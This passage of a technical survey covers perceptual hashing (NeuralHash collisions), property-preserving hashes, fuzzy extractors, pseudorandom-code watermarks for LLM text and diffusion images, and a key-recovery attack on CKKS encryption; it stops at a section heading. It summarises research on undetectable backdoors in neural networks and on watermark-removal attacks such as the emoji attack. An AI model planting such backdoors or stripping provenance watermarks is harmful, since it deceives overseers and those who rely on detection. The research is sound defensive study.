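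On 18 August 2021, a developer using the name Asuhariet Yvgar said he had extracted NeuralHash from an existing version of iOS, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021). Within hours, someone else claimed to have made two different images with the same hash. Apple replied that this was a generic version, not the final one, and that it had never meant the algorithm to be secret. 9to5Mac reported that Apple also pointed to two other protections, and that an attacker would have needed the database of prohibited hashes, which developers could not see, to cause a false match in the live system. Schneier objected the same day, in Schneier on Security's *Apple’s NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (2021), that Apple had considered the cryptography but not how adversaries would treat the system as a whole. A day later,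 Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021) reported two pairs of different, unaltered images with matching hashes in ImageNet, a public image collection.

Apple had postponed the system by 4 September and later dropped the plan. In *Nearly Optimal Property Preserving Hashing*, Holmgren, Liu and colleagues list the privacy problems caused by collisions among the reasons. NeuralHash is still on Apple's devices, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel say the company has not disclosed the hash function's current purpose.

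Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel measured how often NeuralHash fails when nobody is attacking it. They hashed 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces and found 12 pairs that looked different but had the same hash. The first appeared after about 70,000 photographs, whereas an ideal 96-bit hash would need about 2⁴⁸, or 280 trillion. The collection contains about 20 billion pairs, so roughly one pair in 1.7 billion collided, about the rate expected from a 31-bit hash. Collisions were this frequent because faces are alike. Thirty of the 96 bits took one of their two values in more than 65% of the photographs, and many bits tended to agree with each other. A set of pictures without people produced no false matches. NeuralHash also missed about two thirds of the near-duplicates among the faces.

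Apple reproduced these results, but they count only exact matches. According to the paper, Apple's design also allowed near matches, which would have reduced the misses and increased the false alarms. Celebrity portraits may also differ from the material the system was built to find. The one-in-a-trillion figure applied to whole accounts, and Apple engineers have said an account would have needed about 30 matches, so 12 falsely matched pairs neither confirm nor refute it.

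The same difficulty affects PhotoDNA, an older Microsoft hash that uses conventional image processing rather than a neural network. It produces 1,152-bit hashes and counts two images as a match if their hashes are close enough. On the same faces, tightening the distance threshold from 175 to 150 cut the false matches from 32 to 1 but raised the share of missed duplicates from 18% to 24%.

One response is to strengthen existing neural hashes. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) adds a layer of protection around a neural hash without retraining it, and proves that no change smaller than a certain size can make a query evade a match. The guarantee does not cover larger changes or unrelated pictures that match.

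### Property-preserving hash functions

Boyle, LaVigne and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Property-Preserving Hash Functions*, no longer require similar inputs to have equal digests. Their hash h comes with a second algorithm, Eval, which takes two digests and decides whether the original inputs have some property P, such as differing in more than 100 places. The digests must be shorter than the inputs. The hash is robust if, for every efficient attacker A,

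Pr[A(h) outputs x, y with Eval(h(x), h(y)) ≠ P(x, y)] is negligible.

The attacker sees the full description of h before choosing x and y. Ordinary locality-sensitive hashing guarantees correct answers only for inputs chosen without knowledge of h. If P is equality, the definition reduces to collision resistance. If P is similarity, it rules out both kinds of error, so an attacker can neither disguise a copy nor make an unrelated input match. The argument from a series of tiny changes does not apply, because consecutive digests can be close without being equal.

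Most of the theory concerns Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two bit strings differ. Boyle and colleagues allow a gap between close and far distances where any answer is acceptable. For example, Eval might have to classify pairs with fewer than 90 differences as close and pairs with more than 110 as far.

Their simpler construction turns this into many tests of equality. The designer publishes a collection of subsets of the bit positions, with each position in, say, ten subsets. To hash a string, one applies an ordinary cryptographic hash to the bits in each subset and lists the digests. To compare two strings, Eval counts the digests that differ:

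- If fewer than 90 bits differ, they lie in fewer than 900 subsets, so fewer than 900 digests differ.
- If more than 110 bits differ, an attacker would like to crowd them into a few subsets. The designer prevents this by taking the subsets from an expander graph, a pattern in which small sets of positions always spread out. Suppose any 110 positions touch at least 990 subsets.

Eval can then answer "far" whenever more than 950 digests differ. An attacker could make a far pair look close only by finding different bits with the same digest, which would break the ordinary hash. The method needs at least 990 digests of 256 bits each, about 250,000 bits in total, so it only compresses inputs much longer than that.

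Later work removed the gap and shortened the digests. *Robust Property-Preserving Hash Functions for Hamming Distance and More* (Fleischhacker and Simkin, 2020) gave the first robust hash for an exact distance threshold, with security based on a new assumption. *Property-Preserving Hash Functions from Standard Assumptions* (Fleischhacker, Larsen and Simkin, 2021) gave one whose security is based on standard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For n-bit inputs and a threshold of t differences, Holmgren and colleagues used error-correcting codes to shorten the digest to t log n bits, up to a constant factor, plus the length of one ordinary digest.

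Some properties allow no compression. Suppose a digest of an n-bit number x could show whether x is greater than any given number. A binary search would then recover x in n comparisons, so the digest must contain all n bits. Boyle and colleagues prove a similar result for Hamming distance when the gap between close and far pairs is narrow and lies around n/2. For 10,000-bit strings, a hash that separates pairs with at most 4,950 differences from pairs with at least 5,050 cannot be even one bit shorter than its input.

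Holmgren and colleagues prove a lower bound on digest length for any threshold t. Suppose someone has the digest of x and a string y that differs from x in exactly t places. They can flip each bit of y in turn and use Eval to check whether the distance is still at most t. It is only when the flip moves y closer to x, so n checks reveal all n bits of x. Someone who picks an m-bit digest and y at random gets both right with probability 2⁻ᵐ × C(n, t)/2ⁿ, where C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose t positions out of n. This can't exceed 2⁻ⁿ, the chance of guessing x directly, so m must be at least log₂ C(n, t). A 96-bit digest of 1,000 bits could therefore handle a threshold of at most 12 differences, even if no attacker knows the hash function.

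Holmgren and colleagues describe NeuralHash as, in effect, an attempt at a robust property-preserving hash for similar images, which the theory does not yet provide. They suggest describing a complex object by a list of yes-or-no features and hashing the list, but this protects only the comparison of features. If a neural network computes the features, an attacker can look for two unrelated pictures that share them, and no hash of those features can distinguish the pictures.

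A hash that works directly on pixel values would avoid that step. *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ₁-Distance Predicates* (2025) proposes such a hash as a defence against manipulated inputs to neural networks. The hash measures distance by adding up the differences between values, but it handles only an asymmetric version of this distance and guards against only one kind of error. The paper leaves a robust hash for ordinary Euclidean distance as an open problem.

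### A perceptron as a hash function

Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues (2025) ask in *Are Neural Networks Collision Resistant?* whether a neural network can serve as a cryptographic hash, which does not need to preserve similarity between inputs. They use a perceptron, a single-layer network, and swap the usual roles of weights and data. The data are P random examples of N numbers each, and are fixed and public. The input to the hash is a list of N weights, each +1 or −1, and the digest is the list of P labels the network assigns to the examples. A collision is two different lists of weights that produce the same P labels. The digest is shorter than the input if P is less than N.

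With an ordinary sign function, changing a few weights would leave most labels unchanged. Benedetti and colleagues replace the sign function with a square wave, which gives +1 for sums between 0 and δ, −1 between δ and 2δ, and so on. With δ = 0.5, sums of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.2 give +1, −1 and +1. The smaller δ is, the more easily a small change in the sum flips the label.

Many collisions still exist. As δ approaches zero, each label behaves like a coin toss, so two unrelated lists of weights collide with probability 2⁻ᴾ. There are about 2²ᴺ pairs of lists, so some collide as long as P is below 2N. The hash is secure only if nobody can find these collisions.

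The evidence that collisions are hard to find comes from statistical physics. A problem has the overlap gap property if its solutions are either close together or far apart, never at intermediate distances. Benedetti and colleagues use a version in which no group of m collisions can have all its members at intermediate distances from each other. This defeats stable algorithms, whose output changes only slightly when the problem changes slightly. Roughly, if one gradually replaced the random data with fresh data, a stable algorithm's solutions would have to pass through the distances that the gap rules out. For small δ, groups of five and unrelated lists of weights, the gap appears once P/N exceeds about 0.77. Larger groups lower this threshold further.

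When the digest is shorter than the input, the argument fails for two lists that differ in only a few weights. The proposed hash therefore applies an error-correcting code to the input first, so that any two different inputs are far apart once encoded. This step also removes any remaining trace of similarity from the digest.

Benedetti and colleagues calculated that an attack that flips a few weights at a time would fail, because a typical list has no collisions nearby. They also tried a message-passing algorithm that works well on related problems. For δ = 0.6, it found collisions only up to a P/N of about 0.15, well below the predicted barrier for groups of five, which starts at about 0.9.

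This is weaker support than a reduction, which is a proof that any successful attack would also solve another problem that people believe is hard. The subset construction has a reduction, since any successful attack on it also finds a collision in an ordinary hash. Ajtai's 1996 hash function, which computes Ax modulo an integer q, has a particularly strong one, because anyone who can find collisions for random A can also find short vectors in every lattice of a certain size, including the hardest. Benedetti and colleagues conjecture hardness for the perceptron but do not prove a reduction.

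The overlap gap rules out only stable algorithms, and an attacker's algorithm need not be stable. Systems of linear equations can have the same gap between solutions, as Benedetti and colleagues acknowledge, yet Gaussian elimination, which removes one variable at a time and is not stable, solves them quickly. They also note that a version of Ajtai's function modified to resemble theirs would be insecure against the best lattice algorithms. Part of the calculation rests on a guess about the form of a maximum, which they could confirm only for pairs of collisions with δ near zero and otherwise checked numerically on small examples.

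### Rigidity and random projections

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) gives a general reason to distrust constructions like this, although Bogdanov and Rosen also worked on the perceptron. Nearly all cryptography computes in rigid structures such as finite fields, where small changes to an implementation can destroy security. The paper argues that this is because "non-rigid" constructions are almost always insecure. Its example is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. Machine learning has largely solved CAPTCHAs, but neural networks have not broken any standardised cryptographic primitive.

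This lesson comes from experience, not a theorem, but it applies directly to AI-native cryptography, which is meant to benefit from loosening exactness. NeuralHash fits the pattern. The perceptron is a harder case. Benedetti and colleagues see it as an advantage that their analysis depends only on the mean and variance of the data, and that it still works if the wave stops after a fixed number of oscillations. By the rigidity argument, such tolerance is a warning sign. But algebraic structure also helps attackers, as Gaussian elimination shows, so lacking it does not by itself make the perceptron weak.

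Bogdanov and colleagues also describe an exception to their rule. Random projections are random linear maps that roughly preserve distances. Over the real numbers, anyone who has seen the matrix can easily find inputs whose distances it fails to preserve. If the inputs must be integers in a limited range, as pixel values are, finding such inputs becomes a lattice problem.

The matrix contains ordinary real numbers, but restricting the inputs to integers makes collisions hard to find. For example, the map from (x₁, x₂) to x₁ + √2 × x₂ sends (√2, −1) to 0, the same output as (0, 0), but (0, 0) is the only pair of integers that gives 0. Among the other pairs of integers between −10 and 10, the closest is (7, −5), which gives about −0.07. With two numbers, one can try all the pairs. With thousands, near-collisions still exist, but finding very close ones is as hard as the lattice problems behind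 the new encryption standards meant to resist quantum computers.

The hardness extends to deeper networks if training leaves a random first layer unchanged and the later layers stretch or shrink distances only within fixed limits. The paper's main result is that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in such a network that lets them produce near-collisions, and nobody else can detect the backdoor or match its results.

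NeuralHash would not qualify, because its first layer was trained and its final step keeps only signs, which discards distances. A network that did qualify would make a poor perceptual hash. Shifting a detailed photograph sideways by a few pixels can change most of its pixel values, so the two versions are numerically far apart. The limits that stop an attacker from giving unrelated pictures similar outputs also restrict how similar the network can make the outputs for these two versions.

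## Primitives that correct errors: fuzzy extractors and pseudorandom codes

Cryptographers worked with noisy data long before they tried to hash neural network outputs. Two scans of the same finger rarely give the same bits, because people press the sensor at different angles and with different force. A server can check a password by storing its hash and comparing it with the hash of what the user types later. This doesn't work for fingerprints, because two scans that differ slightly have unrelated hashes, so most early systems stored the fingerprint data itself. Theft of that data was serious because, as Juels and Wattenberg noted in *A Fuzzy Commitment Scheme* (1999), a user with ten fingers can switch to a new fingerprint at most nine times.

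Their solution relies on an error-correcting code, a set of bit strings (codewords), any two of which differ in many places. Someone who receives a codeword with a few wrong bits can find the original, because no other codeword is as close. The simplest example has two codewords, 000 and 111, and corrects one wrong bit by majority vote. Normally a sender turns a message into a codeword before sending it. A fingerprint can't be encoded before it is read, so Juels and Wattenberg treat the reading itself as a codeword with errors in it.

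### Fuzzy commitments, secure sketches and fuzzy extractors

Suppose the first reading is 101. The system picks a random codeword, say 111, and XORs the two to get 010. It stores 010 together with a hash of 111, and deletes the reading and the codeword. Later the sensor returns 100, which is wrong in the last bit:

- The system XORs the new reading with the stored value: 100 ⊕ 010 = 110.
- The nearest codeword to 110 is 111, and its hash matches the stored hash.
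- XORing again restores the first reading: 111 ⊕ 010 = 101.

The XOR transfers the error from the reading to the codeword, where the code can correct it. The recovered codeword can also serve as an encryption key. A thief who sees only 010 knows that the reading was 010 or 101. With the stored hash, the thief could find out which by hashing both codewords and comparing the results, so a real system needs far more codewords. For the fingerprint chips of the time, which produced about 540 bits, Juels and Wattenberg suggested a code with 2⁷⁶ codewords of 511 bits. It corrects up to 85 wrong bits, or almost 17%.

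Dodis, Reyzin and Smith turned this idea into a general theory in 2004, and Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2008), in *Fuzzy Extractors*, gave the full version. It has two primitives:

- A secure sketch is a public string s computed from a reading w. Anyone with s and a second reading within t errors of w can recover w exactly, but w remains hard to guess from s alone.
- A fuzzy extractor computes a key R and a public helper string P from w. Anyone with P and a reading within t errors of w can recover R, but to someone with only P, R is within a small distance ε of uniformly random.

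In the example, 010 is a secure sketch of 101. A fuzzy extractor also hashes the recovered reading to a shorter key, using a function picked at random from a suitable family. The correction works for every pattern of up to t errors, including patterns chosen by an attacker. The secrecy of R depends on how unpredictable the original reading was, but not on any hardness assumption.

### The entropy cost

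Dodis and colleagues measure unpredictability by min-entropy. If the most likely reading has probability 2⁻ᵐ, the min-entropy is m bits. A sketch made from a code with 2ᵏ codewords of n bits costs at most n − k bits of it. In the example this is 3 − 1 = 2, and a uniformly random reading keeps one bit, the choice between 010 and 101. The length of the final key is

ℓ = m − (n − k) − 2 log₂(1/ε) + 2.

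For the fingerprint code, n − k is 435, so the formula gives no guarantee for any reading with 435 bits of min-entropy or less. Setting ε to 2⁻⁸⁰, which Dodis and colleagues consider enough in practice, takes another 158 bits. The total is 593, more than a 511-bit reading can supply. The extra hashing is needed because real fingerprints are not uniform. If a reading were perfectly uniform, the 76 bits that select the codeword would already be a random key. But if no finger ever gave the reading 010, the sketch in the example would reveal 101 outright. Juels and Wattenberg proved their scheme secure only for uniform readings, and warned that the theorem fails for others.

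Embeddings, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes for a face or a picture, have the same problem. Their coordinates are correlated, so counting bits overstates the entropy. A designer would need to know the min-entropy, which depends on how often the most common embedding occurs, and a sample can show that it is low but not that it is high. Min-entropy is never higher than the entropy estimated from collisions, so NeuralHash's 96-bit hashes of celebrity faces have at most about 31 bits of min-entropy. Confirming 200 bits in the same way would take around 2¹⁰⁰ faces.

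Many designs split a long reading into chunks and protect each with its own codeword, which leaves little entropy in any one chunk. *Statistical attack against fuzzy commitment scheme* exploited this to recover keys from several iris-recognition schemes with little effort. *Fuzzy Commitments Offer Insufficient Protection to Biometric Templates Produced by Deep Learning* (2020) reports attacks on face-recognition systems, even though some had hoped that deep learning would give steadier readings without losing entropy. It also uses a second neural network to approximate the original embedding from the binary reading.

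*Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (2025) also addresses face recognition. Its definition covers one specific distribution of inputs, whereas the definition from Dodis and colleagues covers every distribution with enough min-entropy. The narrower guarantee is easier to achieve, but it requires establishing what that distribution is.

### Pseudorandom codes

The entropy problem largely disappears when the designer chooses the random data, as a company can when it watermaks its generative model's output by hiding a signal that only the holder of a key can detect. (The fingerprints discussed later identify the model, not its outputs.) If the company reused one secret random seed for every reply, it could look for traces of that seed, but all replies would lean towards the same words in the same positions, and users could notice.

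Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, use a fresh codeword as the seed for each reply. Their new primitive, the pseudorandom code, has three properties:

- Robustness: the key holder recognises a codeword even after a bounded number of errors.
- Soundness: any fixed string, chosen without the key, fails the test except with negligible probability.
- Pseudorandomness: without the key, no efficient attacker can distinguish any number of codewords from fresh random strings.

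Error correction and pseudorandomness conflict, since an error-correcting code needs structure and a random string has none. Pseudorandom codes resolve the conflict by hiding the structure from anyone without the key.

In Christ and Gunn's construction, the structure consists of secret parity checks. Each check is a small set of t positions at which the bits of every codeword XOR to 0. For example, a check on positions 1, 4 and 5 holds for 101100, because 1 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 0 = 0. An unrelated string passes about half of the checks. If each bit of a codeword flips with probability p, it passes each check with probability

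½ + ½(1 − 2p)ᵗ.

With t = 3 and 10% of bits flipped, a check passes with probability 0.756, so a damaged codeword passes about 756 of 1,000 checks, while an unrelated string passes about 500, give or take 16. With 30% flipped, the codeword passes only about 532, and reliable detection takes more checks. Larger sets are easier to hide but tolerate fewer errors. With t = 10, even 10% of errors lowers the count to about 554. If t is a fixed small number, an attacker can try every possible set, so Christ and Gunn let t grow with the logarithm of the codeword's length.

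The encoder also flips some bits itself, and the security proof depends on this noise. Without it, Gaussian elimination would expose the structure. The learning parity with noise (LPN) assumption is that no efficient method, including elimination, works once enough bits are flipped. More precisely, if G is a random binary matrix, s a random secret and e random noise, then no efficient algorithm that knows G can distinguish Gs ⊕ e from random bits.

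The matrix in the construction is not entirely random, because its columns have to satisfy the secret checks. Christ and Gunn give two ways to keep this from being detected. One makes the matrix so narrow that it is statistically close to random even with the checks. The secret s then has only about log² n bits for codewords of length n, so LPN has to resist attackers with more than polynomial time. The other adds a second assumption, called planted XOR, that nobody can efficiently detect sparse relations hidden in a random-looking matrix. Christ and Gunn say this assumption is not standard. They first stated it with parameters that made it false, and corrected them after an anonymous reviewer pointed out the error. All their results still hold after the correction, and the proof from LPN alone was never affected.

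A designer can't avoid such assumptions by substituting an ordinary hash or cipher. *Black-Box Crypto is Useless for Pseudorandom Codes* (Garg, Gunn and Wang, 2025) proves that almost no generic primitive is enough to build a code that tolerates a constant rate of random errors, if the proof uses the primitive only as a black box. But generic primitives are enough when the error rate shrinks towards zero as codewords get longer.

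Under either set of assumptions, Christ and Gunn's codes tolerate changes to any constant fraction of bits below one half, as long as the changes do not depend on the key. The limit is one half because a random string already agrees with any codeword in about half its positions. The theorem applies to sufficiently long codewords but gives no minimum length. *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2025) attacks the robustness of the public-key version, in which anyone can embed a watermark but only the key holder can detect it. The attack fits its changes to the structure of the scheme's errors, and the paper argues that it also defeats stronger definitions of robustness.

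### Putting a codeword into text

Suppose each token is a single bit, and the model gives the next bit probability q of being 1. The sampler uses one codeword bit x for each output bit:

- If q is at most ½, it outputs 1 with probability 2q when x = 1, and never when x = 0.
- If q is above ½, it outputs 0 with probability 2(1 − q) when x = 0, and never when x = 1.

With q = 0.3, the output is 1 with probability 0.6 if x = 1 and with probability 0 if x = 0. For random x, the average is 0.3, which is the model's original probability. The codeword only looks random, but any efficient test that could distinguish watermarked replies from ordinary ones would also break the code. The watermark therefore can't lower the quality of the text by any measure that a computer can evaluate efficiently.

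The output bit equals the codeword bit with probability ½ plus the smaller of q and 1 − q. This is 100% when q = ½, 80% when q = 0.3 and 51% when q = 0.01. The text is in effect a noisy copy of the codeword, so the detector can run the parity checks on it without the prompt or the model. Predictable text, such as a quotation or standard source code, carries almost no signal. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) studies this limit. No pseudorandom code can remove it entirely, because a signal cannot be hidden in the output of a model that has only one possible reply.

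### Putting a codeword into an image

Diffusion image generators start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the noise for a 512 by 512 image consists of 16,384 numbers from a normal distribution. *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (Gunn, Zhao and Song, 2024) takes the signs of these numbers from a codeword and draws their sizes at random as usual. Since the signs of ordinary noise are like coin tosses, the altered noise looks the same to anyone without the key.

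To detect the watermark, the key holder runs the generator backwards to estimate the starting noise. The estimate is imperfect, and numbers near zero are the most likely to have the wrong sign. Gunn and colleagues model the error as additional normally distributed noise and weight each sign accordingly. At their default setting, a recovered value of 2 has an 85% chance of having been positive originally, while a value of 0.1 has only a 52% chance. If this model is wrong, the detector misses more watermarks but does not raise more false alarms, because the proven limit on false alarms holds for any image made without knowledge of the key.

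With false alarms limited to 1%, the detector found every watermark in unaltered images. It found 94% after heavy JPEG compression, at quality 20, which visibly blurred the images. Gunn and colleagues measured quality by FID, a distance between two collections of images for which lower is better. Compared with real photographs, ordinary images scored 76.4 and watermarked ones 76.6, a difference within the margin of error. Gaussian Shading, an older method that uses the same signs for every image, scored 77.9. With that method, repeated prompts for a rose in a block of ice always produced the flower in the same place.

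Gunn and colleagues also trained an image classifier on 15,000 pictures, half of them watermarked, to detect the watermark without the key. It did no better than chance on new pictures, although it quickly learned to detect every other watermark they tested. This is good evidence that a casual attacker would fail to detect the watermark, but a cryptanalyst who knows the design could do better. Most of the experiments used checks on three positions, and there are only about 7 × 10¹¹ ways to choose three positions out of 16,384. An attacker who can recover the starting noise of enough images could try them all. Gunn and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't cover their parameters, and advise against using the scheme where undetectability is critical.

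### Real edits and the noise model

A pseudorandom code counts two strings as a match if they differ in less than a stated fraction of their bits, an exact definition that NeuralHash lacks. Anyone who could tell the code's codewords from random strings could also break LPN, which cryptographers have studied for years. The perceptron hash has no such reduction. Only the data are approximate, and the attacker's chance of success is still negligible in the classical sense. The guarantee is useful only if real edits resemble a limited number of flipped bits.

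Word substitution fits this description fairly well. If each word stands for one random bit, replacing 40% of the words with unrelated ones flips about 20% of the bits. A complete paraphrase flips about half, which is more than any code can correct.

Deletions are harder, because removing one word shifts all later words relative to the checks. In the "emoji attack", a user asks the model to put an emoji after every word and then deletes the emojis. Christ and Gunn handle random deletions by encoding each codeword bit as the majority of a long block of output bits. Losing a few bits rarely changes the majority. Their proof covers any constant rate of random deletions below 100%, but also assumes that the text is varied, with few repeated words.

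A person trying to remove a watermark from text can choose which words to edit, so random deletions are a poor model of the attack. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) proves that detection survives arbitrary insertions, deletions and substitutions if there are few of them. If the entropy of the text is a fraction α of its length, the tolerated fraction of edits is about α⁷, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For α = 0.5 this is below 1%, and for α = 0.1 it is one in ten million. *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (2026) constructs codes for such edits that carry longer messages, but describes the theory as far from satisfactory.

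An attacker who has an image generator's encoder, which turns a picture into the numbers the generator works with, can push those numbers away from their original values. Gunn and colleagues found this attack quite powerful, but it visibly damaged the pictures when it was strong enough to threaten detection. An attacker who can query the detector can keep altering an image until the detector's answer changes. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) addresses such attackers.

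Robustness can also help forgers, because a watermark that survives editing may still mark a picture as authentic after someone has changed its meaning. *Reject and Report* (2026) stores the codeword in the signs of the starting noise and a hash of a draft of the image in the magnitudes, so the key holder can detect when the content no longer matches the hash. As with perceptual hashes, it is difficult to define which images count as similar.

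All these schemes assume that the attacker cannot generate an equally good output without the watermark. Anyone who runs an open model can do so by replacing the codeword with ordinary random numbers. Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models*, train the watermark into the generator or its decoder, so using ordinary random numbers no longer avoids it. They report robustness competitive with that of watermarks added to the finished pixels, at up to 20 times the speed, but they support the watermark's invisibility with measurements rather than a reduction to a problem like LPN.

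## Encryption for approximate numbers: the CKKS scheme and its leak

Fuzzy extractors and pseudorandom codes correct noise, while CKKS, named after its inventors Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song, leaves it in the result and treats it as rounding error. CKKS is a homomorphic encryption scheme, which lets a server compute on encrypted data without having the key. A client could encrypt a prompt, send it to a hosted language model and get back an encrypted answer that only the client can read.

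### Why exact schemes suit neural networks badly

Practical homomorphic schemes hide each message with a small random error. In a toy version that works modulo 97, the key is a number s. To encrypt m, the client picks a random number a and a small error e, and computes

b = m + e − a·s (mod 97).

The ciphertext is the pair (a, b). Anyone who knows s can compute b + a·s, which gives m + e. For example, if s = 3, m = 20, a = 5 and e = 1, then b = 20 + 1 − 5·3 = 6, and decryption gives 6 + 5·3 = 21.

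The error protects the key, because without it anyone who knew one message and its ciphertext could solve the equation for s. Real schemes use polynomials with thousands of coefficients instead of single numbers. Their security rests on the learning with errors (LWE) assumption, a relative of the LPN assumption behind pseudorandom codes, which uses large integers where LPN uses bits.

To add two encrypted numbers, the server adds their ciphertexts. Suppose a second ciphertext encrypts 30, with a = 7 and e = 1, so b = 31 − 21 = 10. The sum of the two pairs is (12, 16), which decrypts to 16 + 36 = 52, the correct total of 50 plus both errors. The server can also multiply encrypted numbers, using an extra public value called an evaluation key, but multiplication makes the errors grow much faster.

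An exact scheme removes the error by rounding after decryption. For example, it might store 2 as 20 and round a decrypted 21 to the nearest multiple of 10. The spacing B between valid values must be more than twice the error, as Li and Micciancio (2021) explain in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers*. Errors grow with each operation, so B typically has to grow at least exponentially with the number of successive multiplications. The alternative is bootstrapping, which refreshes a ciphertext by running decryption on it in encrypted form. Bootstrapping is slow, and a deep neural network needs it many times.

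Exact schemes also handle fractions poorly. The product of 1.23 and 4.56 is 5.6088, which has twice as many decimal places as its factors, and multiplying two such products doubles the number of places again. A neural network doesn't need most of these digits, but an exact scheme has no efficient way to drop them.

### CKKS step by step

*Homomorphic Encryption for Arithmetic of Approximate Numbers* (Cheon, Kim and colleagues, 2017) made dropping digits a basic operation. The client first multiplies each number by a scale factor and rounds the result to an integer. With a scale of 10,000, 1.23 becomes 12,300 and 4.56 becomes 45,600.

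The client then packs many of these integers into one polynomial, which takes the scaled values at a fixed set of points. Adding or multiplying two polynomials adds or multiplies their values at every point, so one operation on ciphertexts processes the whole list. A polynomial with 65,536 coefficients, a common size, holds 32,768 numbers.

Encryption adds the error to the last digits. Song, one of the four inventors, describes the main idea as placing the noise after the significant figures of the message. In the example, the two numbers might become 12,301 and 45,599. Their product is 560,913,299, with a scale of 10,000², or 10⁸.

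The server divides the ciphertext by 10,000 and rounds to restore the original scale, a step called rescaling. The result, 56,091, stands for 5.6091, while the exact answer is 5.6088. Rescaling shrinks the noise along with the message, and its rounding is similar to what floating-point arithmetic does after each multiplication.

Rescaling also divides the modulus, so a ciphertext allows only a fixed number of successive multiplications before it needs bootstrapping. Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026) allow 13 in *ROSETTA*, a system for encrypted text generation. With their parameters, a ciphertext with all 13 multiplications left takes up about 9.6 megabytes, while the numbers it encrypts would take up 64 kilobytes in a 16-bit format.

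CKKS can still only add and multiply (and shift numbers within the list). Functions such as softmax need exponentials and division, so the server replaces them with polynomials. A polynomial is accurate only over a limited range, and a wider range or a tighter error limit requires a higher degree and hence more multiplications. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, keep the range for softmax narrow as follows:

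- Subtract a fixed upper bound from all the scores and divide them by 2ᵏ.
- Apply a polynomial that approximates the exponential function.
- Square every value and divide it by the sum of the squares, using a second polynomial for the division. Repeat this k times.

Each repetition has the same effect as doubling the original scores. For scores of 0 and 1.386 with k = 1, halving gives 0 and 0.693, and the exponentials are 1 and 2. Squaring these gives 1 and 4, and dividing by their sum, 5, gives the correct probabilities, 0.2 and 0.8. The example omits the subtraction because it does not affect the result. Most layers of Llama 3 8B need two repetitions, and the last layer needs five.

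The server cannot read the encrypted scores to choose a suitable range, so Fan and colleagues measured the ranges in advance on sample text and widened them by 20%. They acknowledge that this does not guarantee that every input stays in range. An unusual prompt could push a value outside it, where a polynomial approximation can be very inaccurate.

Within the range, the approximations can be rough. For SiLU, the smooth function that Llama uses instead of ReLU, Fan and colleagues raised the permitted error from about 0.0002 to 0.02, which cut the average degree of the polynomials from 64 to 23. They also relaxed the error limits for other functions. With all these changes, perplexity stayed at 12.79, compared with 12.67 for the original model. The test covered only 1,016 tokens and ran the polynomials without encryption.

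### How a decrypted result reveals the key

CKKS relaxes correctness, and its inventors kept a standard security proof based on LWE. Li and Micciancio showed that the proof did not cover an attacker who sees decrypted results. In the toy example with a scale of 10, the client encrypts 2.0 as 20 and later announces the decrypted value, 2.1. The attacker knows that this stands for 21 and has seen the ciphertext (5, 6), so they compute

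s = (21 − 6)/5 = 3.

The announced value includes the error that was supposed to hide the key, so the attacker can subtract it. If the scheme had rounded the result to 2.0, the same calculation would use 20 instead of 21 and give (20 − 6)/5 = 61 modulo 97, which is not the key. In the toy scheme, the attacker could still try a few values of e, but a real ciphertext has a separate unknown error in each of thousands of coefficients.

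The attacker needs to know a ciphertext and see its approximate decryption, but does not need to tamper with anything. The ciphertext can come from a long computation. Li and Micciancio give the example of hospitals that pool encrypted patient records. A researcher who receives one legitimate statistic, such as an average, could use it to recover the key and then read all the hospitals' records.

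They tested the attack on the main open-source libraries, including Microsoft's SEAL and IBM's HElib, with parameters that give well over 256 bits of security by standard estimates. For typical inputs, the attack recovered the key in all 100 runs of each setting. Each run took between several seconds and a minute, mostly for the encryption and computation rather than the attack.

The attack failed on some very large values. A library uses floating-point arithmetic to turn the decrypted polynomial back into ordinary numbers, which adds a rounding error. The attacker reverses this conversion and rounds to the nearest integers, which works as long as the added error is below one half. The PALISADE library used higher precision in this step, which made the attack slightly more successful. Li and Micciancio also describe a second attack that in theory works despite such errors, so less accurate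 code did not make a library safe. They did not run it because it needs lattice calculations too large for current software.

### A stronger definition: IND-CPA-D

CKKS satisfies indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack (IND-CPA). In this test, the attacker chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one, and guesses which it is. A scheme passes if no efficient attacker can do more than negligibly better than chance. The attacker never sees a decrypted result. Seeing one would not help against an exact scheme, because an attacker who knows the inputs and the computation can already work out the result.

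Li and Micciancio proposed a stronger test, IND-CPA-D, where the D stands for decryption. A hidden bit decides whether the attacker always gets encryptions of the first message in each pair or always of the second. The attacker can make three kinds of request, in any order:

- Encrypt one message from a pair of the attacker's choice.
- Apply a chosen function to earlier ciphertexts.
- Decrypt an earlier ciphertext, provided that both versions of the inputs would give the same exact result.

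The attacker must then guess the bit. The condition on decryption stops them from winning trivially by requesting a result that differs between the two versions. They also cannot submit ciphertexts they have made or altered, so the test still describes an attacker who only observes.

Li and Micciancio prove that IND-CPA and IND-CPA-D are equivalent for exact schemes. For approximate schemes, security can depend on how many decryption results the attacker sees, so a scheme that passes a limited test may fail in longer use. For any fixed number q of at least two, Li and Micciancio construct an artificial scheme that is secure for q decryptions and completely insecure for q + 1.

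### Adding noise before releasing a result

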